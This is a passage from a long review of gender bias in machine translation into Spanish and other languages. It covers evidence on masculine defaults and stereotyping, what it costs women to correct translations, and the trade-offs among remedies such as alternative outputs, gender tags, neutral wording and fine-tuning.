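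Stereotyping raised the feminine share, but the masculine default was much stronger. The contrast with 2021 also supports the idea that "persona" had inflated the number of feminine titles, though the system and the jobs had changed too. Some of the masculine titles are plurals that a reader could take as generic. That does not explain why Elia also used the masculine in 30 of the 217 cases (14%) where the sentence identified a woman in one of the 16 jobs, even though a feminine stereotype should have helped.

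Ceberio and colleagues give no separate figure for "irakasle", so the 76% may not hold for teachers. In one of their examples, Elia translated "irakasleek" (the teachers) as "el profesorado", so it could produce a neutral translation, at least for a group.

### What it would take to show derogation

Savoldi and colleagues classify it as stereotyping when a translation makes a teacher feminine and a lecturer masculine. The lower prestige of "maestra" comes from the noun, not its feminine ending, so a researcher would have to keep the noun constant to show derogation.

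*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) includes a suitable list of 100 Spanish pairs, among them "profesor" and "profesora". The researchers checked by hand that both words in each pair name the same occupation. They built the list for a different purpose, to test whether a model's representations of job titles keep the person's gender. The list could be used to test whether a model ranks two equivalent titles differently, but not to measure how common derogation is in Spanish, because the researchers left out pairs whose meanings differ.

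Translating back into English would test this directly. "Profesora" can mean a schoolteacher or a university professor, so an English translator often has to choose. A researcher could translate sentences that differ only in whether they use "el profesor" or "la profesora" and count how often each becomes "professor". If "la profesora" became "teacher" more often, the translations would be giving women the lower-ranking title more often than men.

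Even that result would need two checks. Women are 62.5% of secondary teachers but 44.2% of university teachers, so a system could translate the woman's title as "schoolteacher" because of these proportions. Sentences that place both people at a university would rule out this explanation. The system might also give women the lower-ranking job whatever noun the Spanish uses. To test for that, the researcher could replace the nouns with "el docente" and "la docente". If the gap disappeared, "profesora" would be the likely cause, and if it remained, bias against women would be the better explanation.

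One result from Salaberria and colleagues is close to this pattern, but for a different job. They also translated masculine and feminine job titles from Spanish into Basque, where both should usually give the same sentence. Google Translate made "lechero" a milk seller ("esne saltzaile") and "lechera" a milk girl ("esne neskato"). The Spanish words differ only in gender, but the feminine translation describes a girl instead of naming her trade. Many of the other differences had simpler causes. For example, "cartera" can mean either a woman who delivers mail or a wallet. The published examples do not include "profesora".

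## The argument that translations reinforce stereotypes

A translation that turns a woman who sells milk into a "milk girl" misdescribes her. Critics of machine translation often claim that such skewed translations also strengthen the stereotypes they contain. For example, Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano (2025) warn in *Sesgos invisibles* that gender bias can pass from uncorrected translations into society. This claim depends on four steps, and research on machine translation directly supports only some of them.

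| Step in the argument | Evidence from machine translation | Evidence from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Translations are systematically skewed | direct, from many tests | not needed |
| Many people read them, often unaware that a machine chose the gender | wide use is clear, but readers' awareness is not | none |
| Gendered titles change what readers believe about a job, or whether they apply for it | apparently none | experiments with text written by people |
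| Translations return to the web and become training data | a plausible mechanism of uncertain size | not needed |

The skew is not in serious doubt. In another test, *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) found that most of 21 systems defaulted to masculine forms when the English did not reveal a person's gender.

The word "reinforce" also implies a comparison. A translation reinforces a stereotype only if its readers end up believing it more strongly than they otherwise would. If they would otherwise have read a human translation, only the difference between the two translations counts, and human translators also choose masculine titles, as the Romanian students did for a woman minister. If they would otherwise have read no translation at all, every masculine translation of "engineer" counts.

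### What readers know about the translations they read

Millions of people rely on machine translation every day in medicine, business and diplomacy, as Kappl notes. Many of them can't read the source, so they can't tell when the software has added a gender. In February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both translated a pair of Finnish sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse," although the Finnish uses the same pronoun, "hän", in both. Displaying both a masculine and a feminine version hints to the user that the source may not specify a gender, but people who later read the chosen version on a website don't see the alternative.

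It is unclear how often readers realize that the gender is a guess, or whether they would discount it if they did. The Finnish example comes from *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers, only 40 of which involved people in assessing bias. In 27 of these, people checked a system's output. Another 12 surveyed users, always about non-binary language, and one worked with affected communities. None of these categories covers experiments on what readers believe after reading a translation, but the review drew on a computational linguistics database, so it could have missed work by psychologists.

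### Masculine generics and the people readers imagine

Experiments on how titles affect readers have used text written by people. Like the French experiments with "musiciens", they suggest that masculine wording brings men to mind. English speakers tend to picture a man when they read a generic "he", according to research summarized in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023). *The Role of Social Class in the Use of Gender-Inclusive Language* (Hodel, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes German research in which women came to mind more readily when a text mentioned them explicitly, as in "Musikerinnen und Musiker" (women and men musicians). It also cites an experiment in which recruiters favoured men less when the job advertisement had a gender-inclusive title.

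The same should happen with machine-written text if readers treat it like any other. But these experiments mainly concern the masculine default. They don't test whether reading "la enfermera" for a nurse of unknown gender strengthens the belief that nurses are women. Most readers already hold that belief, and it is broadly accurate, so another feminine translation may add little to it. A system that translated every "nurse" as masculine might even weaken it. The argument therefore has less support on occupational stereotyping than on masculine forms.

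### Job advertisements

The best-known evidence that wording affects behaviour is a 1973 study by Bem and Bem. Hodel and colleagues report that 5% of women in the study were interested in a job as a telephone lineman when the advertisement used masculine wording, compared with 25% when the wording was gender-neutral.

The fivefold difference is a poor guide to how "ingeniero" affects readers today. "Lineman" contains "man", whereas Spanish speakers use "ingeniero" both for men and as a generic. Hodel and colleagues also describe the masculine advertisement as stereotypically framed, so the advertisements may have differed in more than the title. American newspapers of the period ran separate job columns for men and women, and a woman could reasonably have taken masculine wording to mean that the employer would not hire her. The study also measured interest, not applications.

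Later laboratory studies found similar effects from smaller changes in wording. In a mock job interview described by Hodel and colleagues, women who encountered a generic "he" felt worse and were less inclined to pursue the job than women who encountered "he or she" or neutral terms. A later study replicated the result. *Evidence that gendered wording in job advertisements exists and sustains gender inequality* tested stereotypically masculine vocabulary instead of titles. Readers thought that more men worked in jobs advertised this way, and women found the jobs less appealing. Women's sense of whether they would belong, rather than their view of their own skills, explained the effect.

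Two field experiments have since tested real advertisements. Del Carpio and Fujiwara worked with Get on Board, a Spanish-language site for technology jobs in Latin America. Between April and November 2020, they randomly assigned each of the site's 2,535 new advertisements to either the usual wording or gender-neutral wording. In the neutral version, the site's staff avoided masculine generics where they could and otherwise wrote both forms, so "ingeniero" became "ingeniera/o".

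Across the whole site, neutral wording made practically no difference to women's share of applicants, changing it by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. It did have an effect where it was unusual. For each advertisement, the researchers looked at others with similar job titles posted within three days of it. In the quarter with the fewest neutral neighbours, neutral wording raised women's share by 3.7 points. The share under the usual wording was 14.6%.

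Del Carpio and Fujiwara conclude that women treat neutral wording as information about the employer, which loses its value once most employers use it. A second experiment supports this. Women who had trained for technology jobs with Laboratoria, a Latin American non-profit, read fictional advertisements in both styles. They expected firms that used neutral wording to employ more women and offer better work-life balance, and said they were more likely to apply. These effects were much larger when a woman had just seen an advertisement in the other style. The wording didn't affect whether the women thought they met the job's requirements.

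A German experiment also found no overall effect. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) varied only the titles of 1,898 job advertisements, for example changing "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in", which covers both genders. In business and management, advertisements with the inclusive title each received about 2.4 more applications from women, an increase of nearly 50%. The inclusive title had no clear effect in marketing and sales or in information technology, and it did not deter men in any field. The estimate for business jobs is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no increase to nearly a doubling, and business was the only one of the three fields with a clear result. One of the researchers works for the platform that ran the advertisements.

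Neither experiment used machine translation, but the masculine titles they tested are the ones a translation system usually produces. If applicants do read titles as information about an employer, the effect of a machine's masculine title should depend on the titles around it. On a site where nearly every advertisement says "ingeniero", applicants would learn nothing from one more. A masculine title would stand out in Austria, where an earlier study cited by Hodel and colleagues found inclusive wording in 90% of job advertisements, and where employers who don't use it can be fined. Women there might conclude that a firm was old-fashioned when it had only relied on translation software. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether readers know that a machine chose the gender.

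### Comparisons between languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, looked for effects on a much larger scale by comparing whole languages. They examined how closely the words around "woman" resemble those around "home" and "family", and how closely the words around "man" resemble those around "job" and "money". They compared this with people's scores on an implicit association test, which infers how strongly someone connects two ideas from how quickly they sort words.

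WIA Report's *Does Language Play a Role in Implicit Bias Against Women in STEM* (2020) reports test results from more than 650,000 people. Speakers of languages with stronger gender associations in their text tended to have stronger gender associations themselves. Countries whose languages linked men less closely with careers tended to have more women in science and engineering.

Lewis and Lupyan also found that speakers tended to hold stronger stereotypes if their language made more gender distinctions in its words for occupations, as Lewis explained in an interview quoted in The Swaddle's *Languages With Greater Gender Biases Have Speakers With Greater Gender Biases*. On this evidence, Spanish, with "profesor" and "profesora", would carry more risk of reinforcing stereotypes than English, with "teacher".

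These findings rest on a comparison of 25 languages, so they are less firm than the number of people tested might suggest. Many neighbouring languages share a history and culture that could shape both how people write and what they believe. In an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan acknowledged that the results are correlational but argued that they suggest a causal influence, because the relationship held after various statistical controls. Lewis noted that critics consider the implicit association test unreliable and a weak predictor of behaviour outside the laboratory, and called for experiments and studies that follow people over time.

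Causation could also run from attitudes to language. Hodel and colleagues cite DeFranza and colleagues (2020), among others, for the finding that more egalitarian countries have been more successful in adopting gender-inclusive language. If equality leads people to change job titles, titles and attitudes would be correlated even if the titles had no effect on attitudes. The same objection applies to research cited by Del Carpio and Fujiwara, which found that fewer women had paid work and women had less education where people spoke languages with grammatical gender.

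Studies of bilingual people avoid some of this difficulty because the same community uses both languages. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite one in which bilinguals expressed more support for gender equality when they answered a survey in the less gendered of their languages. This is better evidence of an influence, though changing a survey's language changes far more than its job titles. It also provides little evidence of how much a translated web page would add to the effect of a lifetime of reading and conversation.

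### The route back into training data

People publish machine translations on websites, and developers collect text from websites to train new systems. A skewed translation can therefore become a training example for a later system. Whether this increases the skew depends on how the later system uses its training examples.

Suppose that people writing in Spanish use the feminine for 40% of teachers whose gender is unknown, and that machine translations make up a fifth of the text used to train the next system. (All the numbers here are invented.) The feminine share in the new training text would be

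new share = 0.8 × (share in human writing) + 0.2 × (share in machine translations)

| How the system chooses | Feminine share in human writing | Feminine share in its translations | Feminine share in the new training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| in proportion to its training text | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| always the likelier form | 40% | 0% | 32% |
| always the likelier form | 60% | 100% | 68% |

A system that reproduced the proportions of masculine and feminine forms in its training text would leave them unchanged, but one that always chose the more likely form would exaggerate them, whether that form was masculine or feminine. Reusing such translations as training text could therefore strengthen occupational stereotyping as well as the masculine default.

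But the skew would not necessarily keep growing. A system trained on text with a feminine share of 32% would still use the masculine every time, so the next share would again be 32%. The skew would keep growing only if machine translations made up more and more of the text, or if people started copying them in their own writing.

It is hard to check how closely real training follows this pattern. According to the 2025 review, developers often don't disclose the text they use, and its size makes its influence difficult to study. Developers also filter text and train models further, which can strengthen or weaken the pattern. Filtering with some quality metrics discards more feminine translations than masculine ones, while later training made women more common in OLMo 3's English stories.

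Feminine titles that are already rare may be the most likely to disappear. The review cites research in which feminine forms that were rare in the training text were split into more tokens, and models handled them worse. Hodel and colleagues found that Polish writers use feminine titles more for middle-class professions than for working-class ones. If machine translation made feminine titles even rarer, women in working-class jobs could lose theirs first.

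### Representational and allocational harm

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that a skewed translation can do. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out, and Dawkins and colleagues give the under-representation of women and non-binary people as an example. Allocational harm comes from withholding resources or opportunities, and their example is the extra work that women have to do to correct translations.

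The 2025 review includes an Italian example of unequal portrayal in which "È un professore" becomes "He is a professor" and "È una professoressa" becomes "She is a teacher". Both translations get the gender right, but the second gives the woman a lower-status job. The review doesn't report how often this happens or what causes it. If the Italian sentence describes a university professor, the English misrepresents her even if no reader thinks less of women academics as a result.

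The claims that such translations strengthen stereotypes and eventually reduce women's employment depend on the whole reinforcement argument, but representational harm of this kind does not. Correcting a translation also takes work, and researchers can measure this allocational harm without knowing anything about readers' beliefs.

### The cost of correcting a translation

A woman who machine-translates her professional biography into Spanish may have to change every masculine title, article and adjective, while a man can often leave the translation as it is. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students.

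The researchers ran English sentences through Google Translate in samples of 250. Two different participants corrected each translation, one so that it described a woman and the other so that it described a man. Each participant worked on about 30 sentences, half for each gender, and the order varied between participants. The researchers asked only for essential corrections, and no participant knew the purpose of the study beforehand.

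Some sentences revealed the person's gender, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore". Others came from Wikipedia biographies or recorded talks and did not reveal it. Software recorded the editing time and the number of edits, which the researchers expressed as a rate per 100 words.

| Sentences, target language and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine | Sentences changed out of 250, feminine | Sentences changed out of 250, masculine |
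|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated, Italian, professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 | 142 | 83 |
| Talks, gender open, Italian, professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 | 226 | 58 |
| Biographies, gender open, Italian, professionals | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 | 243 | 70 |
| Biographies, gender open, Spanish, professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 | 242 | 93 |
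| Biographies, gender open, German, professionals | 2 h 12 min | 0 h 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 | 228 | 40 |
| Biographies, gender open, Italian, students | 2 h 08 min | 0 h 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The paper's summary gives four times as many edits, but its detailed results do not support that figure. It also prints 5.5 for the masculine edits in German, where its averages imply 2.5. The gap was smallest when the English text stated the person's gender, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer.

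The students worked faster than the professionals and changed little except gendered words. Some of the professionals' changes, in both versions, were ordinary improvements to the translation. The students' results therefore come closest to isolating the work caused by gender, and they show the widest gap in edits.

The time figures probably exaggerate the relative gap, because sentences that a participant left unchanged count as taking no time, even though the participant had to read them. This affects the masculine versions most, since participants changed only about a quarter of them. The counts of edits and changed sentences don't have this problem.

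The researchers also estimated what a customer would pay a translator for the Italian corrections. They assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 per word. Under one common pricing scheme, correcting a translation costs 35% of that rate if it needs fewer than ten edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs between ten and 20. The masculine versions averaged 4.6 edits and the feminine ones 10.9, so for 5,629 words the prices would be:

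- masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 ≈ €177
- feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 ≈ €203

The customer would pay about 14% more for the feminine version. Under another common scheme, a fixed price per word, both would cost €177 and the translator would do the extra work without extra pay. The 14% depends heavily on where the price bands fall. If the feminine versions had needed slightly fewer edits, they would have fallen into the cheaper band and the price difference would have disappeared, even though they would still have needed about twice as many edits.

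Standard automatic scores predicted this work poorly. For each sentence, the researchers compared the gap in editing effort between the feminine and masculine versions with the gap in BLEU. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time, whereas a score that tracked effort well would have a correlation close to −1. Narrowing the BLEU gap would therefore not necessarily leave women with less to correct.

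Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, as sentences in biographies and CVs often do, so the difference would be smaller in a text that seldom mentions people. The study tested only Google Translate, and newer systems may do better. It still provides direct evidence of an allocational harm from machine translation, which the research on readers' beliefs does not. The harm affects anyone who needs feminine forms, including a man who writes about a woman.

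### Mistakes that editors leave in

A wrong job title that nobody corrects adds no editing time, but it reaches the reader. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano studied how often this happens in an experiment with 29 professional translators in 2022 and 2023. The participants corrected Spanish versions of three European Medicines Agency news items to publication standard, without knowing whether each version came from DeepL, a human translator or DeepL with professional corrections.

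The published analysis covers words for people in one of the news items. DeepL had translated "experts" as "expertos", and none of the 29 participants changed it. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano count this as a failure to correct bias and would have preferred "especialistas", which has one form for both genders. But "expertos" is also the conventional masculine form for a mixed group, so a translator could have noticed it and kept it.

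The titles of the agency's director, Emer Cooke, are a clearer test because Cooke is a woman. DeepL translated them as "presidente" and "director ejecutivo", and the researchers report that 30% of participants left them in the masculine. However, they name only three such participants, which would be about 10% of 29. The percentage makes sense if only about ten people worked on the DeepL version of that text.

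Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano suggest that seeing the masculine form first made it harder to notice as a mistake. Some participants may also not have recognized Emer, an Irish name, as a woman's, although they were free to look her up. None of the three had formal training in correcting machine translation, which the researchers take as a reason to provide it. The study can't show that training would have helped, because it had so few participants and gives no figures on the training of those who did correct the titles. It does show that a masculine title for a woman can get past a professional check and be published.

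## Remedies and what each one costs

"The teacher spoke to the engineer" doesn't specify either person's gender, so it has no single correct Spanish translation. A translation system can show several versions, ask for the missing information or avoid stating a gender. The table shows the Spanish that each remedy would produce.

| Remedy | Spanish for "The teacher spoke to the engineer" |
|---|---|
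| Two outputs | El profesor habló con el ingeniero. / La profesora habló con la ingeniera. |
| Four outputs | The two above, plus: El profesor habló con la ingeniera. / La profesora habló con el ingeniero. |
| One feminine tag for the sentence | La profesora habló con la ingeniera. |
| Separate tags for a woman teacher and a man engineer | La profesora habló con el ingeniero. |
| Neutral rewording | La persona que enseña habló con la persona que trabaja en ingeniería. |
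| New endings | Le profesore habló con le ingeniere. |

### Offering more than one translation

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing a feminine and a masculine form for single English words translated into Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) explains that this required only gender labels in its dictionary. Whole sentences were harder, and Google at first offered both versions only from Turkish into English.

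The Turkish system worked in three steps. A classifier, trained on thousands of human-labelled examples, decided whether the sentence left gender open. The system then produced a feminine translation, a masculine one and one with no gender requested. Finally, a filter rejected the feminine and masculine versions if they differed in anything except gender, such as when one had "really" and the other "actually". The filter was strict, so only about 60% of eligible sentences got both versions.

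Google extended its gender-specific translations to English-to-Spanish sentences in April 2020. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020), which announced the change, also describes a new method for translating into English. The system translates the sentence once, and a second model rewrites the result in the other gender. Google measured bias as the share of translations that add a gender the source lacks. For Turkish, the old method reduced this share by 60% compared with showing a single translation, and the new one by 95%. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

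These figures are for English output, where the rewriter mostly has to swap pronouns. In Spanish, it would also have to change articles, nouns and adjectives.

Two outputs cover only half the possibilities for the teacher and the engineer, because both people are men in one version and women in the other. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, describe a system, developed mostly at Apple, that covers all four. Since *n* people of unknown gender allow 2ⁿ combinations, five people would need 32 translations. The system avoids writing them all out by producing one translation with a choice at each point where gender matters:

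(El profesor / La profesora) habló con (el ingeniero / la ingeniera)

It also links each choice to an English word. If the teacher was angry, "enojado / enojada" would be a third choice, linked to "teacher", so the adjective would always agree with "profesor" or "profesora". An interface could then let the user set each person's gender separately.

To train the system, Garg and colleagues first built about 50,000 examples with such choices for each language. They then used models trained on these examples to add choices to a much larger collection of ordinary translations. The table shows the English–Spanish results.

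| Measure | Ordinary system | Trained with 50,000 examples added | Trained on the enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing alternatives that got them | none | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| Sentences given alternatives that needed them | not applicable | 78.9% | 94.3% |
| Choices linked to the right person | not applicable | 85.2% | 92.5% |
| Gap in BLEU between masculine and feminine versions | 10.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
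| BLEU on general text | 26.0 | 25.9 | 26.0 |

The alternatives did not reduce general translation quality in Spanish or German, but they lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points in French, Portuguese, Russian and Italian. The system also linked about one choice in 13 to the wrong person, so a user who marked the teacher as a woman could find that the engineer's gender had changed instead.

The choices themselves were less accurate, with only 62.4% of those the system produced in Spanish matching the ones in the human translations. A related method that started from the human translation reached 88.1%, so some of the mismatches may have occurred because the system worded the sentence differently.

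Someone also has to choose between multiple outputs. When Garg and colleagues needed a single translation for the general quality test, they kept whichever form the model considered more probable. A website that translates pages automatically would have to do something similar, which would bring back the model's prior bias. The alternatives are also designed to differ only in gender, so a user who sees "profesor" and "profesora" isn't told that a primary school teacher would usually be a "maestro" or "maestra".

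### Supplying the missing gender

A user who knows that the teacher is a woman can tell the system. Google's Turkish system did this internally by putting a "male" or "female" tag in front of the sentence, and it produced the requested gender 99% of the time. But such a tag applies to the whole sentence. If the teacher is a woman and the engineer a man, a feminine tag gives "La profesora habló con la ingeniera", which corrects the teacher's title but makes the engineer a woman.

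Commercial software can have the same fault. Microsoft's *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)* documents a gender setting in Azure, the company's cloud service for developers. The setting takes one value (female, male or neutral) for each target language, so a developer can't set each person's gender separately. It also overrides the source. According to the documentation, the "female" setting should produce feminine output even for a text about a man. A developer who used it to get "la ingeniera" when translating "The teacher said he spoke to the engineer" into Spanish could also turn the male teacher into a "profesora".

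According to the documentation, if a developer omits the setting, a gender-neutral source gets a neutral translation, or a randomly chosen gender if the target language has no neutral term. In one sample response, a doctor of unknown gender becomes the feminine "la médica" in Spanish and the masculine "der Arzt" in German. Rescigno and colleagues' 2019 test of Bing found mostly masculine titles, which random choice would not produce.

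Tagging each person solves the problem of the shared tag. In part of their work, Garg and colleagues put a masculine or feminine marker after every English word for a person of unknown gender, and trained a model on translations that matched the markers. The user has to do more work with this method, or a program first has to find the people in the sentence.

Users can describe the people in a text to a general language model in ordinary words. Garg and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 six examples and asked it to rewrite translations so that all the people of unknown gender were men, or all were women. In Spanish, it produced alternatives for 93.7% of the sentences that needed them, slightly more than a dedicated translation model did. In Russian, it did so for only 58.2%, compared with 89.3% for the dedicated model. The researchers also had to check that GPT-3.5 had changed nothing but gender, and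 running it on their whole training collection would have cost too much.

Some tools ask the user instead of waiting for instructions. Fairslator, which Michal Měchura describes in the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, works alongside any translation system. It looks for ambiguities in the source, asks the user about them and rewrites the translation to fit the answers. It currently translates from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and the University of Vienna is supporting a new open-source version.

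DeepL's Clarify feature also asks questions about gender. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* reports that early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce their questions, which the team reduced to about two seconds. The team also had to limit how often the software asked whether the same lawyer was a man or a woman. The questions don't help if the user doesn't know the answer, as when someone translates a news report about a stranger.

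### Neutral wording

A gender-neutral translation needs no information about the teacher or the engineer, but it is hard to write. "Docente" alone isn't enough, because its article still shows gender. "El profesorado" (the teaching staff) works for "the teachers" but not for one teacher. Spanish has no common epicene noun for "engineer". The neutral rewording in the first table has twelve words instead of six, and "la persona que trabaja en ingeniería" could describe an accountant at an engineering firm.

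Besides being neutral, "docente" covers every level of teaching, so it can't demote a university lecturer the way "maestra" can. However, it drops the distinction between those levels, which a reader may want.

In *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis mainly on Italian, Piergentili (2026) judges neutrality and acceptability separately. The Italian "chi scrive" (those who write) is an acceptable neutral version of "the writers". When a model translated "actors", in the sense of key players, as "persone" (people), the result was neutral but too vague to be acceptable.

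Piergentili got neutral translations from language models mainly by putting examples in the prompt. Some prompts also led the model through questions and answers before the final translation. In a separate project with an Italian e-learning company, Piergentili trained models further to rewrite existing Italian text in neutral language. The company's staff wanted to keep control of the changes and see the reasons for them.

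Testing gender-neutral translation requires both sentences that leave gender open, where the right answer is neutral, and sentences that state it, where the right answer is gendered. Without the second kind, a system could get a perfect score by making every woman's title neutral. Piergentili's test set mGeNTE, which covers translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek, has both kinds and gives a gendered and a neutral human translation of each sentence.

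Scoring is difficult because there are many ways to be neutral. A measure of word overlap such as BLEU could penalise "el profesorado" because the human translator wrote "el personal docente". Piergentili compared three approaches:

- A program measures whether the output is closer to the gendered or the neutral human translation.
- A classifier, trained on artificial examples, labels the output as gendered or neutral.
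- A language model acts as judge, seeing either the translation alone or the translation with its source.

The language-model judge works across languages without special training. It can detect whether "la docente" is gendered from the translation alone, but it needs the source text to determine whether the gender is justified. Piergentili checked this approach against 1,000 hand-labelled outputs.

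General quality metrics are a poor substitute, because most of those that Zaranis and colleagues tested favour gendered translations.

### New endings and pronouns

Some Spanish speakers use "-e" in place of "-o" or "-a", with "le" as the article, as in "le profesore" and "le ingeniere". This keeps the sentence short and names the professions exactly. It also gives non-binary people forms of their own.

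Piergentili tested gender-neutral Italian forms, including endings written with an asterisk or the letter "ə", on a test set called Neo-GATE. Coverage is the share of expected words that appear in the translation in any form, and accuracy is the share of those that have the new ending. If a test has 100 expected words and a system produces 80 of them, 40 with the new ending, coverage is 80%, accuracy is 50% and the combined score is 40%. A separate measure counts new endings that are malformed or in the wrong place, because a model that added "ə" to everything would otherwise look better than it was.

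Readers also have to recognise the new forms. In the EAMT proceedings, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem report an experiment on Dutch subtitles for the Netflix series *Sex Education*, in which a non-binary character is called "they". Human translators mostly used "hen" or "die", existing Dutch words that have recently become non-binary pronouns. A machine translation system used the ordinary Dutch word for plural "they" in all 19 places where the pronoun was the subject.

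The researchers showed each viewer a 90-second clip with one of three versions of the subtitles, without saying whether a person or a machine had chosen the pronouns. The 77 viewers in the analysis considered the machine's version the least suitable. Most were young and came from the researchers' own networks, so the wider public might be less receptive to all three versions. Dutch pronouns are an easier case than Spanish job titles, because the new Dutch forms require no new noun endings.

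### The Real Academia Española and its critics

The Real Academia Española rejects the gender-neutral ending "-e" as unnecessary and foreign to Spanish word formation. It holds that the masculine generic "los profesores" already includes women, so Spanish needs neither a new ending nor the routine use of "los profesores y las profesoras". On this view, a translator who avoids the masculine generic makes the text longer or stranger unnecessarily.

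Advocates of inclusive language reply that wording should be judged by whom readers picture, and experiments suggest that masculine wording brings men to mind. These advocates favor different remedies. Spain's Ministry of Justice recommends existing neutral words such as "el profesorado", which the academy has no grammatical reason to oppose, while supporters of "-e" want a form for people whom neither "profesor" nor "profesora" describes.

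The disagreement is narrower when the person is known to be a woman. The academy's dictionary lists "ingeniera" and "profesora", and its defence of the masculine generic does not extend to calling a particular woman "el ingeniero". The academy's argument is also weaker for one particular "profesor" than for "los profesores". A system that follows the academy could therefore reasonably use the masculine plural for a mixed staff, but would still need another solution for individuals.

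### Retraining on selected examples

Developers can also change the system's default behavior so that the user has nothing to choose. Instruction tuning does this to some extent, though it left most titles masculine in the Italian tests. Zahraei and Emami (2025) tried a more targeted version in *Translate With Care*, for translation into English from six genderless languages, including Turkish, Persian and Finnish.

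Zahraei and Emami's 3,950 test items each mention a man and a woman, then use a pronoun that could refer to either. In one Turkish item, Sally and Adam are rivals, and "o" (he or she) runs faster. Translating "o" as "he" adds a gender and also makes Adam the faster runner. Zahraei and Emami prefer the translation "One runs faster." They call an item a bias case if a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun.

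Google Translate used "he" in 75% of the bias cases and "she" in 19%. The ratio of "he" to "she" was almost six to one in sentences about leadership and under three to one in sentences about traits associated with women, so the system both defaulted to the masculine and stereotyped.

The researchers then fine-tuned mBART, an older open translation model, by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. They started with 1,810 items and varied the wording to make 5,430. The next table shows how often each model used a neutral pronoun for bias cases in the test data.

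| Model | Neutral pronoun in bias cases |
|---|---|
| mBART before fine-tuning | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.5% |
| mBART fine-tuned on Indonesian only | 84.6% |
| mBART fine-tuned on several languages | 93.4% |

When the context showed who was meant, as with an astronaut who cooks in zero gravity, the fine-tuned model chose "he" or "she" rather than "one", and did so almost as accurately as GPT-4. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in its training examples.

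The comparison is too harsh on GPT-4. The 2.5% seems to count only "one", which GPT-4 used in that share of bias cases across the full dataset. It used "they" in another 13%. Zahraei and Emami treat "they" as referring to both people, but some readers would accept it as a neutral singular. Counting every "they" as neutral would raise GPT-4's share to about 15%, still far below the fine-tuned model's. GPT-4 was also a 2023 version and had no instruction to use "one", the answer the researchers wanted.

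Zahraei and Emami chose "one" over singular "they" because "they" can also be plural, but "One runs faster" is less natural English. Singular "they" was a practical alternative, since Sun, Webster and colleagues, in *They, Them, Theirs* (2021), had already trained a model to rewrite English sentences with it, and the model made errors in fewer than 1% of words.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at ordinary translation. On a general test set, its score on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, fell by 0.14 to 0.21 in all six languages. Its word overlap with human translations also fell slightly. Mixing ordinary sentences into the fine-tuning data might have reduced these drops.

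The result doesn't carry over directly to translating "The teacher spoke to the engineer" into Spanish, which would need a neutral way to write both nouns and their articles, whereas English already has a neutral pronoun that can replace "he". Retraining can also replace one default gender with another, as when the adjusted OPUS-MT used the feminine for every mechanic in Ukrainian.

### Visibility and the penalty on feminine titles

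Semantic derogation complicates the choice between these remedies. "La ingeniera" shows that the engineer is a woman, but a feminine title can lower how people rate her, as it did in some of the Italian experiments. A neutral title would seem to avoid this penalty but would hide her gender.

This dilemma arises only when the source text identifies the person as a woman. If the engineer's gender is unknown, "ingeniera" doesn't reliably make a woman visible, because the engineer may not be one. The problem then is how to translate without knowing the gender, and the possible penalty on a feminine title has little bearing on that.

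The simplest argument for using the feminine title for a known woman is accuracy, since her gender is clear from the source and the standard Spanish title marks it too. Supporters can add that people may stop penalising feminine titles once they are used to them, which would fit the contrast between Polish and German readers. A translation system that used the feminine for every woman could help people get used to these titles without any individual woman having to be the first to use one.

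But the women in those translations would bear any penalty in the meantime, most of them without having chosen to. Familiarity is also unlikely to help titles in "-essa", so a system could prefer "avvocata" to "avvocatessa" where both are in use.

The argument for neutral titles is that gender is usually irrelevant to whether someone can teach or build a bridge. Neutral wording treats men, women and non-binary people alike, and it can't be wrong about anyone's gender. But readers may still picture a man, so a woman in a male-dominated job could go unnoticed. Nobody has shown that a neutral title avoids the penalty, either, because the experiments on "avvocata" didn't test one.

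The same problem affects non-binary people. Daems and colleagues cite the distinction between indirect non-binary language, which avoids gendered words, and direct non-binary language, which uses new forms such as "-e". Indirect language is less controversial with a general audience but can make non-binary people invisible.

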